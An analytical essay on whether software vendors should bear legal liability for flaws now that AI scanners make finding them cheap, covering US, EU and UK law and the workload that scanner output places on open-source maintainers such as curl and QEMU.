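Courts can use Hand's formula to decide whether someone was careless, but they must also find that the person owed the injured party a duty of care. Most American claims against software vendors fail on that point. Musser (2025) explains why in *Software Torts and Software Contracts*, a note in the *New York University Law Review*. Courts have let people sue when software caused physical injury, for instance when a heart monitor burned a patient's heart. But most software can only cause financial harm, such as lost business or the cost of cleaning up after a breach, and under the "economic loss rule" vendors generally have no duty to avoid causing such harm by accident. Some states apply the rule less strictly. Vendors also disclaim liability in their licences, and courts routinely enforce the disclaimers.

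A judge may therefore never compare the cost of a search with the expected harm. Cheap discovery strengthens the case for changing the law but does little to help someone who sues under current law.

Official proposals for change go back to 2020, when the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, created by Congress, recommended making "final goods assemblers" liable for attacks that exploit known, unpatched vulnerabilities. An assembler is the company that puts the finished product together, so the proposal follows the argument from control. The Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023 also called for legislation, and for placing responsibility on those best able to prevent harm, not on the open-source developer whose component ends up in a commercial product.

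Congress has not passed such a law. In *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*, Alexander Martin (2026) writes that the American proposals stalled for years over how to define the standard of care, and that the Trump administration has since withdrawn several secure-software requirements for federal suppliers. Musser thinks it will probably take another prominent attack on the US government to revive official interest.

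### European and British law

The European Union has gone further with its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Weightmans' *The Law Commission has launched its first review of product liability law* confirms that the directive covers AI and software, including software updates. Liability is strict, so a claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A missing security update can count as a defect.

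The directive does not apply to open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. But a manufacturer that builds such software into a commercial product is liable if the component is defective and causes damage. If a flaw in a volunteer's library lets someone sabotage a heating controller and burn down a house, the homeowner can claim from the controller's manufacturer but not from the volunteer. The 2023 American strategy proposed assigning liability in the same way.

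Strict liability makes Hand's comparison largely unnecessary, but cheap discovery can still matter. The directive gives manufacturers a defence if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. If the manufacturer still controls the product after the sale, for example through updates, knowledge that became available after the sale also counts. A vendor will struggle to use this defence for a flaw that a widely available AI tool can find. However, courts already interpret such defences narrowly, so the practical change may be small.

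The bigger limitation is that only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the loss of data that they do not use professionally. The directive would not compensate a business for lost production, and the power company with the outdated libcurl.dll could not claim under it.

Northern Ireland is due to adopt the directive by 9 December, according to CMS's *Product Liability reform*. The rest of the United Kingdom still relies on the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which was written for physical goods. On 8 October the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, proposed extending the act to software and AI systems, including downloaded ones. Its *Product liability* also proposes compensation for destroyed or corrupted data, and a presumption that a product is defective when proving it would be exceptionally difficult. That could help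 a claimant who has no access to the vendor's code. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the commission expects to publish its final report late that year.

These proposals also focus mainly on consumers, whereas British politicians have worried more about losses to business. The 2025 hack of the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the economy an estimated £1.9 billion. That November, a parliamentary committee called the lack of vendor liability one of the most pressing threats to the country's economic security, according to The Record's *Software companies must be held liable for British economic security, say MPs*. The committee wanted developers to be liable for "avoidable" vulnerabilities, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Report Proposes Liability For Software Provider Insecurity* reports. More vulnerabilities would presumably be avoidable if they were easier to find.

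In its budget of 28 October 2026, the British government promised a consultation in 2027 on "where liability for cyber breaches should sit". According to Alexander Martin, this is the first time a British government has formally committed to examining the question, though the commitment is one bullet point in a 166-page document. The government has not said whether it is considering a right to sue, legal requirements for vendors, or both. Officials are expected to keep any new rules compatible with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which relies on fines.

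### How many flaws are too many

Everyone in the debate accepts that software will always contain some flaws, so a liability law needs a standard for when a vendor has done enough. Musser describes years of attempts to define one. Some scholars would ask whether the vendor could reasonably have designed the product without the flaw, and others would ask whether it took reasonable care while developing it. Many would add a safe harbour that protects vendors who follow set practices, such as checking before release that their code contains no vulnerability listed in a public database.

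AI tools could allow a more demanding check. A law could require vendors to scan their own code with a good, widely available tool before each release and to deal with the serious findings. It would not have to specify an acceptable number of flaws. It would also avoid a weakness in proposals that cover only known vulnerabilities, which give vendors a reason not to look for flaws if "known" means known to the vendor.

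But what a scan finds depends on the tool, and the tools change quickly. curl's October release fixed far more vulnerabilities than the Mythos scan had found in May, though new code may account for some of the difference. A court applying the formula would still have to decide how recent a tool the vendor should have used and how often it should have scanned. It would also have to count the cost of sorting and fixing the findings as part of the burden.

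### Innovation and ruinous claims

The software industry has long warned that liability would stifle innovation. According to vtrandy's *Cybersecurity's Original Sin (Standalone)*, BSA, a trade group whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, has opposed it in every major legislative campaign since the 1990s. BSA represents companies that would have to pay, but others share the concern. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* says software has driven American growth for two decades and warns that lawsuits could bring that growth to a dramatic halt.

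Security work takes effort away from new features. According to a Lawfare essay, pressure from other companies and policymakers once led Microsoft to stop 8,500 employees from developing Windows features and spend two months retraining staff to design secure software. The episode shows that a large vendor can afford a major security effort, though it also weakens the case for liability because Microsoft acted without the threat of lawsuits. Cheaper discovery should reduce the cost of complying with stricter obligations.

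The danger of ruinous claims is harder to dismiss. In 2017 Russian-backed hackers spread the NotPetya malware through an update to accounting software from Linkos Group, a Ukrainian company. The damage came to about $10 billion, far more than a company like that could pay. Musser writes that Linkos almost certainly could not have stopped such capable attackers. A negligence standard might have spared the company, but strict liability without a cap or a safe harbour would not have.

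### Bugs and vulnerabilities

Musser supports more liability for developers but argues against tying it to vulnerabilities, which most proposals do. In 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that shut down computers worldwide, causing losses that also came to about $10 billion. It appears to have rushed the update out untested. Because no attacker was involved, most proposals would expose Linkos to claims but not CrowdStrike. Musser adds that courts are usually reluctant to hold one party liable for another's crime, especially if that party wouldn't be liable for carelessly causing the same loss itself. The comparison with failing brakes has the same problem, because brakes can fail without anyone committing a crime.

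The boundary between a bug and a vulnerability is also unclear, as the curl team's disputes over CVEs show. A bug may be exploitable only in certain configurations, or become exploitable when someone thinks of a new technique. Discovery alone can also create a lot of work. After researchers found a severe flaw in the open-source library Log4j in 2021, one US federal agency spent 33,000 hours dealing with it. Most proposals would compensate only for actual attacks, so they would not cover this kind of work, which cheap discovery could make much more common.

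Musser's last objection is that vendors who are liable for vulnerabilities but not for other bugs have reason to rush out patches for minor vulnerabilities, even if the patches break something. AI makes this worse by producing long lists of minor vulnerabilities.

These are good reasons not to single out vulnerabilities, but they do little to weaken the argument from cheap discovery. The same tools find ordinary bugs, which made up most of OSS Scanner's claims about curl, and Hand's formula applies equally well to both. But covering all bugs would expose vendors to even more legal claims. Musser would therefore limit who can sue rather than which flaws they can sue over, and treat faulty development like professional malpractice. Developers would be liable only to customers with whom they have a contract, or something close to one, so a volunteer who gives code away to strangers would normally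 not be liable to them. The power company could sue the vendor whose application installed the old libcurl.dll, once it had identified that application.

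## How the maintainers' experience complicates the argument

Under Hand's negligence test, the burden of searching for flaws includes sorting the findings, fixing the flaws and getting the new version to users. Maintainers do much of that work, so their experience is a good guide to how heavy the burden is.

### Triage and repair

Stenberg's October slides quote an example from Contrast Security, a company that sells application security tools. In Contrast Security's *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners*, its researchers describe using Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, to scan a business application of 1.8 million lines. The scan took seven hours, cost $315 in fees and returned 3,560 findings. The researchers put the cost of a security engineer at $72 an hour and allowed half an hour to read each finding and trace the code:

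3,560 × ½ hour × $72 ≈ $128,000

The review would cost about 400 times as much as the scan, not counting the cost of any fixes. If the flaws in this application carried an expected loss of $100,000, a vendor would be careless to skip a $315 precaution but not a $128,000 one.

This estimate comes from Contrast Security, which recommends monitoring running applications instead and sells that monitoring. It also assumes that an engineer reads every finding. Reading only the 1,000 findings the model rated high severity would cost $36,000, though the ratings were unreliable. One "critical" finding concerned a database query that used a fixed value no attacker could change.

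The researchers also tried a set of AI agents that each looked for one class of flaw. These agents produced fewer but better findings. But from a partial run, the researchers estimated that covering the whole application would cost $43,000 to $107,000 in computing fees, or $65,000 to $150,000 with triage included. The computing fees would have offset much of the savings on engineers.

AI triage could reduce the work. When three models from different companies voted on a set of findings, they confirmed 15% and left 57% for people to examine. Engineers then judged half of the remaining findings false. Those models are no longer the newest, and OSS Scanner did much better at curl, where nearly all its claims identified something that needed fixing. The ratio of 400 to one probably won't last. But someone still has to decide how much accurate findings matter, and that was the slow part at curl.

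Another result from Contrast Security is more awkward for a legal duty to scan. The researchers ran the same scanner three times on a smaller application, and only 6 of roughly 35 distinct findings appeared in all three runs. A vendor could scan conscientiously and still miss a flaw that an attacker finds the next day with the same tool, and it would be hard to call that vendor careless. If each later scan produces a different list, a vendor also can't assume that only the first will be expensive.

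Repair is slower still. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, cites Anthropic's public count in *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* (June 2026). Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects, which had patched 97 of them, or 6%. Many of the reports were recent, so that share has probably risen. The security firm Trail of Bits, which supplies fixes for the flaws it finds, lists 2,036 potential bugs and 466 merged fixes, or 23%. Supplying fixes probably helps, though the two counts cover different bugs and periods.

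AI may also be getting better at writing those fixes. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimates that about 80% of the code changes people send to SwiftTerm, a library for terminal programs, now involve AI. He writes that the fixes have gone from "flat-out wrong" to roughly right over the past year. This is one maintainer's impression of ordinary changes, and security fixes may be harder.

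Then the fix has to reach users, and publishing it shows attackers where the flaw was. According to the Atlantic Council, Anthropic's security team reported that its Mythos Preview model had turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working attacks within hours, for about $2,000 each. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises an article by Anil Madhavapeddy, who argues that AI agents can build attacks from public clues about a flaw, so projects need to patch and release faster. Finding and fixing more flaws upstream can make users less safe for a while if their vendors are slow to update.

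Supporters of liability can reasonably reply that an application of 1.8 million lines may have thousands of customers, so the expected harm could be far above $100,000, and the vendor can spread the cost of triage across those customers. The vendor also mostly controls distribution, as the outdated libcurl.dll showed. Counting the full cost gives small vendors with few customers a better excuse. For large vendors, it mainly changes what a court should ask, from whether the vendor ran a scan to whether it dealt with the serious findings.

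### Costs that fall outside the sale

Hand's formula counts the cost of a precaution, whoever pays it. That didn't matter in the barge case, because the owner would have paid for its own watchman. But a software vendor can run a $315 scan and send the results to the maintainers of its components, who would need $128,000 worth of time to read them. A stronger duty to look for flaws could encourage this. FFmpeg's developers were already complaining about Google's bug reports arriving without patches when no such duty existed.

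Bennée (2026), in *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age*, describes the work of reading a bug report sent to QEMU, an open-source program that simulates one computer inside another. The report ran to nearly 4,000 words and included a purpose-built test program. It takes a reader some time to work out its central claim, which is that if someone tampers with the data QEMU sends when moving a running simulated machine to another host, the receiving end shuts down. Bennée could not tell whether this was critical and expected that an expert on that part of the code would have to look. Another reporter filed 120 plausible issues within a few minutes. In June QEMU abandoned its security email address, which had routed every report through one volunteer, so that more people could share the work.

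The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) deals with this problem more directly than any liability law. It sets security requirements for software and connected devices sold in the EU, and public authorities enforce them. It does not itself compensate victims. Most of its duties apply from 11 December 2027.

The Act mostly addresses "manufacturers" (here, vendors). They must exercise due diligence over the components they build in, including open-source components that nobody sells. A manufacturer that identifies a vulnerability in a component must report it to the component's maintainer and deal with it in its own product. If it has written a fix, it must share the code or documentation with the maintainer. It also may not ship a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities, meaning ones an attacker could effectively use under practical conditions.

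The Act also requires vendors to test their products regularly for as long as they support them, so the ban does not simply reward vendors for not looking. Under guidance the European Commission published on 27 July 2026, repeating the same test unchanged is not enough, and manufacturers must check whether new threats or vulnerabilities call for different tests, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). A regulator could reasonably ask a manufacturer why it had never tried an AI scanner.

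One duty has been in force since 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must notify the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product, or that a severe incident has affected its security, and must send a fuller notification within 72 hours. For an exploited vulnerability, the final report is due no later than 14 days after a fix is available, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. This duty should not lead manufacturers to send anyone long lists of scanner findings, because the only vulnerabilities it covers are those that attackers are exploiting.

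### How the Act treats maintainers

Volunteers who publish code without monetising it are outside the Act. It was less clear whether the Act covered someone like Stenberg, who gives curl away and sells support for it. A recital in the Act's non-binding preamble lists charging more than cost for technical support as a possible sign of commercial activity. The OpenSSF's *Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) Brief Guide for Open Source Software (OSS) Developers* warns that "things change" for developers who try to profit from supporting their software. Under the July guidance, however, merely offering paid support separately does not count as placing the software on the market. The guidance is not binding, but Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) predicts that the authorities will use it to interpret the Act consistently.

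The Act places open-source software stewards between manufacturers and volunteers. A steward is an organisation, such as a foundation, that gives lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use. Stewards must have a policy for secure development and for handling vulnerabilities, cooperate with the authorities, and report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. The European Commission confirms that they face no fines under the Act. According to an Eclipse Foundation summary, their reporting duties depend on whether they provide non-technical help, infrastructure or engineering. No company or foundation owns curl, so it may have no steward.

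The guidance also limits what manufacturers have to report upstream. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, they should use a project's own reporting channels and follow its disclosure policy. They do not have to report a vulnerability if they can confirm that the maintainer already knows about it, if the component no longer has a maintainer, or if they no longer rely on the original maintainer for fixes. This should prevent some duplicate reports, although a manufacturer may have to write to the maintainer to confirm that they already know.

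The Act's reporting duty begins when a manufacturer has identified a vulnerability, so an unchecked line of scanner output should not trigger it. But a nervous compliance department may forward the line anyway, and the Act does not penalise this. Manufacturers must share any fix they write, but they can satisfy the Act without writing one, for instance by removing the component. The Act does not require them to pay the maintainer for triage.

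Article 25 of the Act, *Security attestation of free and open-source software* (2024), might save maintainers from answering the same questions for every customer. It allows the European Commission to create voluntary programmes for assessing open-source software, and manufacturers could then rely on the results in their due diligence.

### Whether vendors would pay

Maintainers can also refuse the work. In July 2026, curl did so for everyone except paying support customers, and the pause brought it no new support contracts. Stenberg reports that several other projects took time off too.

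If large companies won't pay for security support even when it is the only way to get it, stricter duties might only make them more demanding. But the pause is weak evidence that they won't pay. Stenberg announced it in *curl summer of bliss* (2026) on 15 June, about two weeks ahead, which gave large companies little time to approve a purchase. More importantly, the Act's duties to handle vulnerabilities did not yet apply, so the pause showed how vendors act when they can ignore the problem without consequences, which liability is meant to change.

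Meyers and Gibert (2024), in *Questioning the Conventional Wisdom on Liability and Open Source Software*, doubt that liability would change vendors' behavior in the way maintainers hope. Vendors might use fewer open-source components and write more of their own code. They think it more likely that companies would restrict their programmers to a preapproved list of components, vetted internally or by a trusted third party. Both worked at Chainguard, which sells vetted open-source software and would profit from this outcome, but the prediction is still plausible. A paid intermediary could send fixes upstream, but could also keep most of the money and leave the original maintainers no better off.

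The outcome may depend on how easily a vendor can manage without the maintainer. Anyone may modify open-source code, so a vendor whose report goes unanswered can fix its own copy. It must then reapply the fix to each new version, which gives it a reason to get the fix accepted into the original project. Better AI coding tools would weaken that reason by making private copies easier to maintain.

Companies have paid voluntarily, but mostly through grants. These include the $12.5 million that AI and cloud companies committed in March. GitHub's *Securing the supply chain at scale* (2025) describes a fund that pays maintainers to take part in a three-week security programme and had helped 71 projects by August 2025. Such a course can make a project better at handling reports, but it does not pay anyone to read the reports that arrive the next year.

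### Ways to protect maintainers

Most proposals that would keep duties on vendors exempt open-source developers, as the Cyber Resilience Act and the Product Liability Directive largely do. Meyers and Gibert object to a complete exemption because some developers distribute malicious code on purpose. In 2018 users discovered that event-stream, a component with over two million downloads a week, was stealing account details from Bitcoin wallets. In 2024 someone who had become a maintainer of XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, put a backdoor into it. Meyers and Gibert knew of no legal case against anyone responsible for such packages.

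Their exception would apply only to people who knowingly cause harm, whom computer crime law may already cover, and not to a volunteer who makes a mistake or leaves a report unread. A law could include this exception and still protect every maintainer who has complained about AI reports.

Their suggestion for vendors could affect those maintainers more. They would consider treating it as bad practice for vendors to ship components that nobody supports any longer, since these get no security updates. They admit that an abandoned project can be hard to tell from a stable one. A vendor's lawyers might also question whether a project that closes its inbox for a month is still supported. Maintainers could therefore feel pressure to accept every report or lose their users, even if they were fully exempt from liability.

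Another proposal is that whoever finds a flaw should check it and supply a fix. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and its parent company, Microsoft, reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six projects. According to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Microsoft model scanned the code, GitHub's security team removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers tested the remaining findings and worked out fixes. They spent about two days per project on manual checks.

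By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the reported flaws, and 14 of the fixes had reached users in a release. A maintainer of ImageMagick, an image-processing program in the pilot, said that understanding a security report normally takes 30 minutes to an hour. At that rate, the 99 reports would have taken at most about 100 hours to understand. Even 2,000 raw findings at half an hour each would have taken 1,000 hours, so most of the time saved came from not sending maintainers the other findings.

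Microsoft announced a new version of its security model along with these results, so it had reason to present them favorably. The six projects were already receiving money from GitHub's fund, and there was no comparison group. Still, a large company seems able to spare a few days for checking. Even then, fixing bugs remains the constraint. A maintainer of Netty, a networking library in the pilot, said that fixing them depends entirely on maintainers' limited time.

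It would be hard to legally require everyone who reports a flaw to check it first. Many reporters are anonymous, and a volunteer who has found something dangerous shouldn't have to write a patch before warning anyone. Vendors and AI companies are easier to identify. The Cyber Resilience Act could require manufacturers to reproduce a flaw before reporting it upstream and to propose a repair where they can, with an exception for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. This would modestly extend the duty to share existing fixes.

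The Atlantic Council essay gives AI companies similar advice but does not propose a law. It recommends having outside security firms verify findings before maintainers see them, giving priority to flaws under attack, and paying for infrastructure, guidance and direct support. It advises companies to show restraint and not to use open-source projects as testing grounds for their own benefit or use the findings to win business customers. It also recommends publishing more data on what the searches cost and how maintainers respond. Only 27 of the 1,611 entries on Anthropic's dashboard had public details at the time, so outsiders could hardly judge whether the searches were worth the maintainers' effort.

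### Where the two sides part

Few people in this debate want volunteers held liable for honest mistakes or defend sending them raw scanner output. There is more disagreement about how vendors would respond to liability. Supporters such as Easterly expect companies to invest in security once neglecting it costs them money. Meyers and Gibert think much of that investment may go to intermediaries or to replacing components. Once the Act's main duties apply, it should be possible to check how many vendor reports sent upstream include fixes and whether projects like curl sell more support contracts.

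They also differ on whether money can relieve the shortage of maintainers. Funding could presumably let part-time maintainers work more hours, but Stenberg already works on curl full time and was still overloaded. Newcomers need a long time to learn a large codebase well enough to judge a subtle flaw, so a sudden legal deadline could lengthen the queue of reports before funding adds any reviewers.

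The hardest disagreement is over which flaws are worth the effort to fix. Catanzaro and Valsorda would let maintainers set their own priorities, but a vendor has to consider its own product, where a flaw that is trivial for most users may be exploitable. If a component's maintainer thinks a repair can wait and the vendor's lawyers disagree, the vendor can write the patch itself, and supporters of liability think it should be required to. Someone upstream still has to review the patch if the vendor wants it in the component's next release.
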